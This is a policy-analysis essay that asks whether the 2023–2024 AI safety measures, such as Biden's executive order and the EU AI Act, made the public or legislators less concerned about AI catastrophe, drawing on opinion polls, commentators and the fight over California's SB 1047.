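Researchers often use an interrupted time series to test whether an event changed a trend. They fit a line to the figures from before the event, extend it, and see whether the later figures depart from it. In its simplest form the model is:

Y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

Y is the level of attention in month t, and T is the month of the event. D is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The trend before the event is b, any sudden change in level at the event is c, and any change in the trend afterward is d. If the measures made people lose interest, c or d should be negative.

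Suppose a newspaper archive had 100 articles on AI extinction in June 2023, and eight fewer each month until October. (These numbers are invented.) If that decline continued, December would have 52. If the archive actually had 50 in December, the executive order would explain almost none of the drop, even though the number of articles had halved since June. If it had 30, something besides the earlier decline probably reduced coverage around the time of the order.

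The result depends heavily on the shape assumed for the trend before the order. Interest in a news story often falls steeply at first and then levels off, but the straight line in this example falls below zero by July 2024. The number of articles can't be negative, so the order would appear to have raised attention whatever the actual count. YouGov's surveys can't support even a straight line, because only two predate the order and both were conducted in the same month.

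The timing of the measures also makes their effects hard to separate. Monthly figures can't distinguish the order from the Bletchley summit, or the Seoul summit from the Council's vote. Combining each pair still leaves five events between October 2023 and August 2024. If we gave each event its own jump and change of slope, on top of the original trend, we would have to estimate twelve numbers from the 24 monthly figures for 2023 and 2024. A model that flexible could fit almost any curve, and we could end up attributing a dip to whichever measure came just before it.

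Weekly data would help with this, and a comparison between countries would help more. Americans and Europeans saw the same chatbots and read about the same extinction statement, but their governments acted at different times. If domestic law is what reassures people, Americans should have relaxed from the end of October 2023, and people in the EU mainly after the political agreement that December or the votes of the following spring. Britain had a safety institute but no comparable law, so Britons should have relaxed less than people in the EU did. Europeans also heard about Biden's order, though, which may have reassured some of them earlier.

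The figures above cannot be used to test it. YouGov surveyed only Americans, Google's chart combines data from the whole world, and Seismic surveyed people in Britain, France, Germany and Poland only in June 2025. YouGov's surveys show only that American concern did not fall any faster than before in the rest of 2024, when the new measures were a European law and a set of voluntary promises. Americans would have had less reason to find these reassuring than an order from their own president, but the surveys are too small to establish such a slight difference in speed.

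### Other events on the same dates

Other news could have produced the same decline. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, less than three weeks after Biden signed his order, and YouGov's survey of 20 November fell in the middle of the crisis. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls with a fake recording of Biden's voice, and deepfakes and the presidential election that November gave reporters more immediate AI dangers to write about. Party loyalty may also have mattered. Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers about AI's threat to humanity in August 2023, but in July 2024 Republicans promised in their platform to repeal Biden's order, which may have made worry about AI look like a Democratic cause. Reports that new models were improving less than companies had hoped came mainly in November 2024, too late to explain the fall in concern to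 39% by March of that year. The board crisis and the deepfakes fit the timing of that earlier fall about as well as the measures do, and they could have lowered concern even if nobody believed that governments had dealt with the risk.

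## Did anyone believe that the problem was handled?

Some people believed that the problem was handled, but they seem to have been a minority, and most of them can't have got the idea from the executive order or the AI Act. At the end of 2024, five in six people in a very large international survey knew of no AI law or policy in their own country. Investors, campaigners and journalists knew much more about the measures. Some of them thought that people worried about AI risk had got much of what they wanted, while others thought that those people had lost or had exaggerated the danger.

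### Most people had not heard of the measures

AP-NORC (2023), a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 1,017 American adults how much they had heard or read about "AI chatbots or tools". The poll ran from 19 to 23 October 2023, ending a week before Biden signed his order. Although ChatGPT had been out for almost a year, 12% had heard a lot and 54% had heard only a little or nothing. People who had barely heard of AI chatbots are unlikely to have followed the news about a long executive order on such systems.

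The best evidence on awareness of the law itself comes from a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI in their country.

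The AI Act was in force throughout the EU by then, but it made little visible difference to awareness. The Czech Republic, an EU member, had the lowest awareness in the study, at 5%. Norway, which is not in the EU, had the highest among the richer countries, at 32%. In the United States, Britain, France and Germany, fewer than 17% knew of any such law or policy.

Somewhat more people recognise the law when the question names it. Around the end of 2024, the polling company Forsa asked 1,001 Germans whether they had ever heard of "the European AI regulation (EU AI Act)". Only 28% recognised the name, or thought they did, according to The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*. Some companies were also unaware of the Act, although some would have to obey it. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, published *Jedes vierte Unternehmen beschäftigt sich mit dem AI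 Act* (2024) five weeks after the Act entered into force. It reported that about a quarter of German companies had heard nothing of the new rules.

Low public awareness seems to be normal for European technology law. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, began to apply fully in February 2024. In a survey described by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), awareness of that law was highest in Hungary (28%), Finland (24%) and Germany (23%). An analyst who worked on the survey thinks Hungarians knew more because their government had quarrelled with EU institutions over the law. If he is right, people learn about a law when politicians fight over it, and most will not notice one that passes in a routine vote.

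A law can't reassure people who don't know it exists. In YouGov's surveys, the share of Americans who worried that AI would end the human race fell by ten percentage points between April 2023 and December 2024. If fewer than 17% of Americans knew of any law or policy on AI, well over half of those who knew would have had to stop worrying because of it to explain the whole fall. None of the experiments on reassurance produced an effect close to that size.

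However, someone might have read about Biden's order in October 2023, felt relieved, and still felt relieved a year later, even if they no longer remembered the order when a researcher asked.

### Somebody must be working on it

People can also believe that someone is dealing with a problem without knowing who or how. News reports can easily give that impression. The Hill's *Majority of Americans think AI will increase 2024 election misinformation*, an article about the same AP-NORC poll, mentioned in passing that the federal government "has been taking action to address the risk of AI". A reader could forget the executive order and still believe that the government was doing something about AI risk.

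KPMG's figures suggest that many people think this way. The researchers asked whether respondents agreed with four statements, including that AI regulation was adequate and that current law helped make AI use safe. On average 43% agreed, although only 17% knew of any law or policy. So at least roughly a quarter of respondents thought the safeguards were adequate without knowing of any rules behind them. In the United States, 29% thought the safeguards were adequate, and by the same reasoning at least one in eight Americans thought so without knowing of any rules.

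This attitude fits Shepherd and Kay's theory that people who find an issue hard to understand come to trust the government with it. But under that theory, this trust can arise without a new law or a summit. Agreement was highest in India (73%) and was 69% in China, and neither the executive order nor the AI Act was written for either country. The Chinese answers also suggest that people can find the rules adequate and still worry. There, 67% were at least moderately concerned about the risks of AI, so at least about a third of respondents must have been both satisfied with the safeguards and concerned.

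If the AI Act and the executive order had given people a vague sense that AI was under control, more people should have thought the safeguards adequate in 2024 than in 2022. The researchers asked the same questions in 17 countries in both years, and the average rating of the safeguards was 4.0 each time. In nine countries, the share who thought the rules adequate tended to fall. It fell furthest in Germany, from 41% to 31%, while the EU was agreeing on and adopting the AI Act. The share of Germans concerned about AI's risks also rose from 65% to 79%, and concern did not fall in any of the 17 countries.

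These are probably the most important figures on what the public believed, because they compare beliefs from before and after the measures. They do not quite rule out an effect, because AI changed a great deal between the two surveys. People who would have thought the rules of 2022 hopeless against the chatbots of 2024 may have kept some confidence because governments had added new ones. In the thermostatic model, this would be a case where the amount of policy people wanted and the amount they saw both rose. But even then, the measures would have only stopped people from becoming more dissatisfied, rather than making them relax.

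The questions were also about AI in general or particular uses of it. Someone could think the law useless against deepfakes and still assume that the military, for example, would never let an AI system get out of control. None of the polls in this section asked people whether they thought governments were dealing with the risk of extinction, which a direct test would need to ask.

### Did Americans trust their government with AI?

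American pollsters have asked more directly whether the government was doing enough and whether it could do more. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for government oversight of AI to prevent catastrophe, published one of these polls in *Vast Majority of US voters … Support President Biden's Executive Order on AI*. YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) covers spring 2024. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults from August 2024.

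| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Soon after the order; 1,132 registered voters | Should the government do more to regulate AI? | 75% it should do more; 18% it has done enough; 6% it has done too much |
| YouGov | 19–21 March 2024; 1,043 adult citizens | How much confidence do you have in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively? | 26% a great deal or a fair amount; 65% not much or none; 9% not sure |
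| McClain and colleagues | 12–18 August 2024; 5,410 adults | How much confidence do you have in the US government to regulate AI effectively? | 62% not too much or none |
| McClain and colleagues | The same survey | Are you more concerned that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough: 64% of Democrats, 55% of Republicans |

(The wording is approximate, except that YouGov's is close to the original.)

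The 18% who said that the government had already done enough are the closest we have to a count of reassured Americans in the weeks after the order. In the same poll, 69% supported the order, so at least 44% of voters both supported it and wanted the government to do more. Ipsos' *There’s strong bipartisan support for Biden’s executive order on AI* reports similar approval, with more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans in favour of standards for testing whether AI systems are safe. This doesn't show whether they expected the standards to work. Ipsos found it "a little unclear" how much impact the order would have.

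An organisation that campaigns for regulation may ask questions that make regulation sound attractive. In a later poll by the institute, which TIME reported, three-quarters of respondents from each party preferred a careful approach to moving as fast as possible. But the institute had described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. The institute's results would be weak evidence on their own, but YouGov and Pew do not campaign for AI regulation, and their respondents were no more reassured.

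When Pew surveyed Americans in mid-August 2024, Biden's order was more than nine months old, companies had made their promises in Seoul, and the AI Act had been in force for about two weeks. Majorities in both parties were still more worried about too little regulation than too much, although the measures should have persuaded Americans by then that enough had been done, if they were ever going to. Pew also surveyed AI experts, who presumably knew more than the public about what governments had adopted, and 53% of them had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

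It is hard to tell how much these answers have to do with AI. In August 2024, with Biden in office, 70% of Republicans lacked confidence in the government on this question, compared with 54% of Democrats. The Next Web cites a Pew survey from March 2025, two months after Trump's return, in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI. The questions may have differed, but the reversal suggests many people were giving their opinion of the president. In 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, close to YouGov's 65% from two years earlier.

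About a quarter of Americans did have some confidence, and perhaps some of them paid less attention to AI risk as a result. But the claim holds only if the measures gave them that confidence, and no one polled the same people before October 2023.

### Little urgency to lose

Morning Consult polled 2,203 American adults for Axios on 27–29 October 2023. Regulating AI ranked 11th of 15 priorities, behind issues such as avoiding a government shutdown and reforming health care. Only 27% called it a top priority, although 69% were concerned about the development of AI. Axios wrote that the public's lack of urgency might allow Congress to put off decisions until after the 2024 election. The poll ended the day before Biden signed his order, so the order can't have caused these results.

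The same poll is some evidence that people had given up. In it, 44% of women and 23% of men said that regulating AI was not even possible. That is about a third of adults, more than the share who told the AI Policy Institute a little later that the government had done enough. People who think AI is impossible to regulate might well ignore news of a regulation, and a pollster who measured only attention could wrongly conclude that they were satisfied.

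Americans who did learn about a law seem to have wanted more regulation like it. On 13 December 2023, days after the EU's negotiators reached their agreement, the AI Policy Institute described the AI Act to 1,222 American voters. After the description, 48% supported its passage, 13% opposed it, and almost two in five had no clear opinion. But 64% said the United States needed similar testing requirements for powerful models. They did not treat the European law as a reason for America to do less, though the question again mentioned putting safety before speed, which probably raised support.

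The AI Act was European respondents' own law, but they did not seem much more reassured. In the Forsa survey, 68% of Germans had little or no trust that German and European policy would limit the negative effects of AI through laws and regulations. In 2025, YouGov asked people in seven EU countries whether effective regulation of AI or encouraging its development mattered more, and majorities of 55% to 73% chose regulation. They may have wanted governments to enforce the AI Act properly rather than pass another law, so this result is weaker evidence of demand for new policy than it seems.

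### What the governments claimed

The governments rarely said that they had solved the problem. Biden made large claims for his order but also asked Congress for legislation, and the British government said that its AI Safety Institute was not a regulator. Both presented their measures as a first step, so a careful listener would have expected more to follow.

The European Commission had more reason to sound confident, since the EU had passed a law. Roxana Mînzatu, an executive vice-president of the Commission, said "We have a strong basis of rules" and named the AI Act as one of them. She was commenting on a survey in which 84% of Europeans said that AI at work needed careful management, and she added that the Commission would look at how those rules were applied. This is closer to a claim that the problem was handled, but she was talking about privacy and jobs.

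Edelman's theory would predict that the ceremony matters more than the qualifications. Television viewers who saw Biden sign the order probably remembered that he had acted, if they remembered anything, and not that he had asked Congress to do more. But the polls show that few of them concluded that the government had done enough.

### The people who had asked for rules

Campaigners knew what the measures contained, and they publicly welcomed them and asked for more. At the end of November 2023, a month after Biden signed his order, AI Policy Institute director Daniel Colson said in the institute's *New Poll* that the turmoil at OpenAI proved the need for "aggressive public policy interventions now". Yoshua Bengio likewise welcomed the promises companies made at Seoul and asked for more.

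Critics more concerned with the harms AI was already doing were not satisfied either. Sacha Haworth runs the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. She wrote in WRAL TechWire (2023) that the order encouraged her but could have done more to protect competition. She listed scams, election interference and discrimination in housing and criminal justice among the harms, and said that Congress needed to pass legislation.

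AI companies were less critical of the executive order, and Quartz reported that the industry widely applauded it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its emphasis on testing "seems good" because you can't manage what you can't measure. That is a reason to welcome tests as preparation for managing the risk, but it hardly suggests that anyone was managing it yet.

Public statements like these are fairly weak evidence of what campaigners believed. An organisation that campaigns for regulation has little to gain from announcing that governments have introduced it, and might lose donors by doing so. Matthew Barnett's essay for the Effective Altruism Forum is better evidence because he was writing for colleagues and had no campaign to sustain. But his optimism rested mainly on rules that governments had not yet adopted.

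### How commentators explained the quiet

By the end of 2024, people often said that the argument about AI catastrophe had cooled. Writers who tried to explain why disagreed about what role the EU AI Act and the Biden executive order had played.

Air Street Press, the investor's newsletter, gave the measures the most credit. It noted that American national security bodies had received early previews of o1, an OpenAI model, and said that anyone who did not want to "bomb GPU clusters" should be reasonably happy with the past year of regulatory progress. But it attributed much of the calmer mood to other causes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned Congress about biological weapons in 2023, then published a 15,000-word essay on the benefits of AI in 2024. The newsletter said such shifts were partly due to money and politics. It also pointed out that deepfakes had not wrecked elections,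 and that AI agents were still too unreliable for many of the more sophisticated crimes people had imagined. Its readers include entrepreneurs and investors, who benefit when people are calm about AI, so it had some interest in concluding that the worriers were satisfied.

Axios wrote in May 2024 that the people who wanted caution about AI had lost, and so had the critics of its present harms. It said those harms had grown since ChatGPT appeared, while the critics had been pushed aside or had left the leading companies in protest. It described Biden's order as one of the few footholds both groups still had in Washington, not as a reason to stop worrying. It did say that the public had relaxed in one way, because doomsday seemed more far-fetched as people got used to the limits of the AI tools they could try.

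TechCrunch's article about 2024, published on 1 January 2025, also described a defeat. The passage that OODA Loop reprinted recalls that 2023 had looked like the start of a renaissance in technology regulation, and says that the vision of AI that drowned out the warnings in 2024 also benefited the industry's "wallets". A summary of the article mentions the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued for fast development with little regulation so that a few companies would not monopolise AI and America could compete with China. People who accepted his argument could think that rules were the greater danger without believing that the government had made AI safe.

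Techdirt held that the danger had been exaggerated all along and called the AI Act a "cautionary tale". It said the movement against existential risk had gone from the fringe to the mainstream, influenced Congress and the EU, and then provoked a backlash. This is a different way for a law to reduce support for further action. A reader who agreed with Techdirt would want less regulation because they thought the AI Act had already given too much to people worried about AI, not because it made them feel safer.

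| Commentator | Explanation for the quiet | Part played by the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Air Street Press | Partly handled, partly exaggerated, partly commercial | Safety advocates got much of what they wanted |
| Axios | Lost | A remaining foothold for the losers |
| OODA Loop, reprinting TechCrunch | Lost | 2023 had seemed to promise more regulation |
| Techdirt | Exaggerated | The AI Act showed what panic could lead to |

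Four commentators are too few to show how common each view was. But Air Street Press was an outsider describing how safety advocates ought to feel, and the advocates who spoke for themselves were mostly asking for more. Barnett is the clearest example of an insider who was partly reassured. If many others were like him, they would have been people who decided where to direct money, staff and political effort, and their change of mind would be easier to find in what they stopped working on than in opinion polls.

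## Did lawmaking and advocacy slow down afterwards?

Legislators and campaigners kept working on AI throughout 2024. American states passed more than twice as many AI laws as in 2023, and in August California's legislature passed a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. But the new laws seem mostly to have dealt with other problems, such as deepfakes and discrimination, and California's governor vetoed the bill. Several of its opponents had cited Biden's executive order or the US AI Safety Institute. Their letters are therefore a good place to look for signs that people who knew what governments had adopted thought AI risk was handled.

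### More AI laws, mostly about something else

The fullest counts come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly compilation by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

| What Stanford HAI counted | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related laws passed by US states | 49 | 131 |
| AI-related bills proposed in the US Congress | 171 | 221 |
| US federal regulations that mention artificial intelligence | 25 | 59 |
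| National laws that mention artificial intelligence, in 116 countries and territories | 30 | 40 |
| Sessions of legislatures that mentioned artificial intelligence, in 75 countries and territories | 1,557 | 1,889 |

These figures are only comparable within one edition of the index. Maslej (2024), who manages the index, gave the number of federal bills proposed in 2023 as more than 180 in *From Capability to Consequence*, but the later edition gives 171. Other organisations also count differently. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* found 99 new state laws in 2024, not 131, out of 634 bills. For 2025 it found 144 laws out of 1,208 bills, so on its count state lawmaking was still growing a year later.

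Every total in the table rose, which is evidence against the idea that governments lost interest in AI after 2023. But a law counts as AI-related no matter what problem it addresses. Stanford HAI describes five of the state laws from 2024, none of which is about AI risk. Alabama made it a crime to spread deceptive AI-generated media before an election, California required labels on AI-generated content, and Colorado acted against discrimination by automated systems. New York made social media companies disclose their terms of service. Massachusetts set aside $1.26 billion for computers, cybersecurity and broadband, including $25 million for AI in state government.

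Deepfake laws account for a noticeable part of the growth. Before 2024, five states had laws against deepfakes in elections, and another 12 or 15 passed one that year (the index gives both numbers). If each passed only one, these laws make up about a tenth of the state total.

The count of legislative sessions is even less informative, because a session counts once whether members debated AI all day or mentioned it in passing. A count of organisations that lobby on AI would have a similar flaw, since it would treat a company that wanted to stop a safety bill the same as a charity that had helped to write it. Congress proposed more bills but passed only four in 2024.

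So the totals can rise even while legislators lose interest in catastrophic risk. A close look at the most prominent American bill on the subject is a better way to tell whether they did.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, authored the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, known as SB 1047. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by giving a covered model substantial further training that cost more than $10 million. A state agency could change the computing threshold starting in 2027.

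The bill was about "critical harm", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
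- other harms of comparable severity.

Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and be able to promptly shut down the model and every copy the developer controlled. It would also have needed a written safety protocol that set out how it would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. The public would have seen a redacted version, and the state's attorney general could have asked for the full one. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. It could not have punished employees who told the authorities about a serious risk.

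Most importantly, the bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sued, and Anthropic (2024) noted that he could have asked a court to intervene before any harm occurred. No landmark measure then in force gave an official comparable power.

However, the bill was not very strict by the standards of the 2023 pause letter. It would have allowed training to continue and would not have required anyone to get a licence. The chatbot imagined earlier, which took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, would have been too small to fall under the bill.

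### Who supported it

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the extinction statement in 2023, supported California's SB 1047. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they and two colleagues called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They wrote this nine months after the executive order and days after the AI Act entered into force, so they clearly did not think either had made a California law unnecessary.

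Supporters of SB 1047 included groups that mostly work on other subjects. Center for AI Policy's *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* (2024) introduces a joint letter with the consumer group Public Citizen and the Incarcerated Nation Network, among others. So some critics of AI's present harms were willing to campaign for a law about future harms.

Anthropic was more hesitant. It had asked for many changes, and the legislature adopted some of them in August. For example, the amended bill no longer created a Frontier Model Division to issue detailed guidance, and it gave officials less scope to act before any harm occurred. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain.

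Amodei's reasons show urgency. He thought serious misuse of AI was possible in as little as one to three years. He wrote that the federal government might in theory be the best body to deal with it, but he feared that "Congressional action simply will not occur in the necessary window of time". He also expected the US AI Safety Institute to produce guidance that California could use in its own rules, so he saw the institute as a reason why a state law could work.

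### Did opponents say that the risk was already handled?

Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Mozilla and eight Democratic members of Congress from California among the bill's critics. The table shows what six opponents wrote about the bill and existing measures.

| Opponent | Date in 2024 | Main objections | Existing measures |
|---|---|---|---|
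| Zoe Lofgren, member of Congress | 7 August | The science is immature, the risks are hypothetical, and open-source developers would suffer | Federal guidance on testing "does not yet exist" |
| Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, members of Congress | 19 August | The same, and states should defer to Congress here | Controls on dangerous materials exist, and more federal rules may come |
| OpenAI | 21 August | The federal government should regulate these models | The executive order, Bletchley and Seoul are signs of progress |
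| US Chamber of Commerce | 22 August | The bill is premature and would hurt small companies | The bill would duplicate federal efforts |
| Two technology trade groups | 30 August | Developers cannot foresee every misuse | Leading companies already work with the US institute |
| Governor Newsom | 29 September | The bill regulates models by size and ignores how people use them | The US institute is preparing guidance |

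The trade groups SIIA and CTA came closest to saying that AI risk was being handled. In their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), they wrote that the federal government was "already coordinating with industry" and that leading companies were working closely with the US AI Safety Institute on the safety of the most advanced models, which they called a sensible way to proceed. The day before the request, the bill had passed its final vote in the state Senate, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the institute test their new models before release, as GZERO Media (2024) reported. But the trade groups also wrote that the science of measuring AI safety was still in its infancy, so even they were describing unfinished work.

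OpenAI (2024) listed the most existing measures. Under the heading "Existing federal efforts to address AI risks and benefits", it said it was encouraged by progress in the White House and Congress. Elsewhere it named the Bletchley and Seoul texts. It described the executive order as including "a series of voluntary commitments", though the order made reporting compulsory for the largest models. OpenAI also supported a bill to give the US institute congressional backing. The Verge Today reported that a bill to write the institute into law never passed.

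However, OpenAI mainly argued about which government should act. It wanted national rules instead of a patchwork of state laws, and it did not claim that the existing measures were enough. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His reply is a weak answer to the objection that states should not regulate AI safety at all, but it supports the view that OpenAI objected more to California's role than to safety rules.

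The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that the bill's requirements were "premature, and would duplicate the federal efforts". These two objections are hard to reconcile. If it was too early to require safety protocols and audits, the federal government could hardly be requiring them already. In fact, it only required companies to report, and they could choose whether to work with a federal institute.

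Members of Congress mostly made the opposite argument, that nobody yet knew how to make AI safe. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren told Wiener that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that his bill relied on federal guidance nobody had written. She also thought the bill paid too much attention to "hypothetical existential risks" and too little to discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. She could hold that view without believing that anyone was handling existential risks.

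Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) called AI safety an "unsolved technical challenge" but offered some reassurance, saying that robust controls already existed for many of the physical ingredients of weapons and that federal agencies were considering more. They thought California should defer to Congress. After the veto, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

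The bill's supporters found this argument unconvincing. Before the final vote, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the groups behind the bill, answered the House members in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi was surprised that members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI would try to stop a state from acting. A few days after the veto, Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) quoted a letter reminding members of Congress that they had offered ongoing federal work as an alternative to the bill. Its writers now wanted that work finished.

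Other opponents made arguments that did not depend on Biden's executive order. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) said the bill's fundamental problem was that it regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, feared that a developer who had tested a model properly could still be liable after someone else modified it.

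The landmark measures therefore gave opponents an extra argument, but probably not their main reason for opposing the bill. The letters also can't show that their writers felt reassured. OpenAI would have had to comply with the law, and the trade groups represented companies that might have had to, so they had an interest in describing federal work as adequate whatever they privately thought. In the carbon tax experiments, people who were offered a less burdensome measure became less willing to adopt a more burdensome one, whereas in the SB 1047 letters, companies offered the less burdensome measure themselves.

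### The governor's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that the bill could give people "a false sense of security" about how well the state controlled AI, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought small, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

Newsom's argument is close to Edelman's account of symbolic reassurance, but he used it as a reason not to pass a law. If partial rules can make people complacent, voluntary ones can too. Later in the message, he cited the US institute's forthcoming guidance and his own executive order of September 2023, under which state agencies were studying the risks to California's infrastructure. He called these "just a few examples of the many endeavors underway", but did not consider whether they might also make the public feel safer than it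 was.

Newsom wrote that he disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve", and that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected that the bill ignored whether people used a model in a risky setting, and that it lacked a basis in evidence about how AI was developing. He also mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which helps to explain his caution.

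In the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047, California governor Gavin Newsom signed over a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks". Roll Call quotes a lawyer who put the number at 17 and gave deepfakes, transparency about data and labelling as examples. California thus gained many AI laws in the same month that it lost its main bill on catastrophic risk. Anyone who looked only at the number of laws would think that legislators felt a growing urgency about all AI risks.

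Roll Call also reports that the bill had passed both houses easily. Most of the legislators who voted on it in August 2024 evidently thought the executive order and the AI Act had left work for California to do. Some may also have found it easy to vote yes because they could expect the industry to blame mainly the governor for signing it.

### What the measures made easier

The landmark measures also helped people who wanted more law. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the effect of an adopted policy on later politics, and SB 1047 is a clear example. The law firm Foley noted that the bill's computing threshold mirrored the one in Biden's executive order. The bill also used the order's figure of 10^20 operations per second to define a large computing cluster. Its first three kinds of critical harm closely resemble the order's three examples of dangerous abilities, which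 were weapons, cyberattacks and escaping human control.

Borrowing the order's threshold had advantages for Wiener. A company that already had to work out whether it must report a model to the federal government could use the same calculation in California. Opponents who praised the order would also find it harder to call its threshold absurd, though they still objected to the duties Wiener attached to it.

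The promises companies made about safety had a similar effect. Anthropic pointed out that some companies had still not adopted a safety policy, and that nothing stopped the others from making misleading statements about theirs. SB 1047 would have required companies to have a safety policy and banned misleading statements about it. Its successor, SB 53, kept both rules. Senator Wiener's office said the new bill would turn the voluntary practices of several Californian developers into law, to put developers on an equal footing.

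SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill dropped a requirement for independent audits and limited its main duties to companies with revenue above $500 million. The committee also notes that developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut down a model, while SB 1047 would have required them to be able to do so. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The legislature had returned to catastrophic risk within months of the veto and accepted a weaker bill, but it made the concessions in response to complaints about the burden on companies, not because anyone thought the risk had gone.

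Colorado's law of May 2024 covers "high-risk" AI systems, a category also used in the EU AI Act. It requires developers and users of these systems to prevent discrimination, and it lets people correct or appeal decisions that AI has made about them. The shared category suggests that European ideas had reached American legislators, though it doesn't prove borrowing. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, contrasts the Colorado law's focus on discrimination with SB 1047's focus on critical harm to public safety. Colorado's law therefore shows that AI regulation was spreading, but it is little evidence of urgency about AI risk.

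*The State of State AI 2025* (2025), by the privacy think tank FPF, found that state lawmakers moved away from broad laws like Colorado's in 2025 and towards narrower disclosure rules. About 9% of the bills FPF tracked that year became law, and most of those dealt with the government's own use of AI or with public investment.

### From public argument to drafting

Work on AI in Washington, London and Brussels became more technical in 2024. The three cases differ, but the shift can look like a loss of urgency to someone reading the news.

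In the US Senate, a bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer held private forums with executives, researchers and critics in the autumn of 2023. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, was among the speakers. In May 2024 the group published a roadmap that covered dangerous AI among many other subjects. It called for $32 billion a year in public spending on AI research outside defence and left committees to write most of the laws. The senators had heard the warnings and responded mainly with a plan to invest, which suggests that they had other priorities, not that they considered the risk dealt with. By December a House task force was advising against "undue burdens on developers in the absence of clear, demonstrable risk", in a passage that Techdirt quotes.

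Britain's Labour government took office in July 2024 promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, then postponed the bill. The promise is more informative than the delay, because Britain already had the best-known AI safety institute in the world, and a party that thought this was enough would not have promised a law as well. The delay could mean ministers felt less urgency, but new governments postpone bills for many reasons. That August, the same government cancelled £1.3 billion of planned spending on computing and AI, saying its predecessor had never properly funded it.

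The EU is the clearest case of implementation. The European Commission set up its AI Office in May 2024, with more than 140 staff according to Stanford HAI. On 14 November the office issued the first of four drafts of the code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote the draft in four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk identification, risk reduction and company governance. Those three were working on questions that matter for catastrophic risk when the subject had largely dropped out of public debate.

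The duties for general-purpose models would begin in August 2025, so the people drafting the code had a legal deadline and would have had to produce something whether or not they felt any urgency. The Act therefore kept officials working on the problem, much as Peters and Hogwood would expect. It may also have led some of the most knowledgeable people to comment on drafts instead of writing articles.

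OpenAI (2025) then asked California to let companies use the European code, and their agreements with the renamed US institute, to show that they complied with the state's own rules. This is a more precise version of the argument against SB 1047. Existing measures would substitute for part of a new one, and the European code was backed by a binding law.

### Campaigners asked for more

Many campaigners asked for more afterwards, which suggests that they did not feel reassured. The pause letter of March 2023 had called for a six-month pause. In 2024, *A Narrow Path* called for 20 years, and the Center for AI Policy wanted strict licensing and criminal liability for developers. Both 2024 examples come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic writing in Techdirt, who considers such demands authoritarian. She argues that safety advocacy expanded in 2024 and provoked a backlash.

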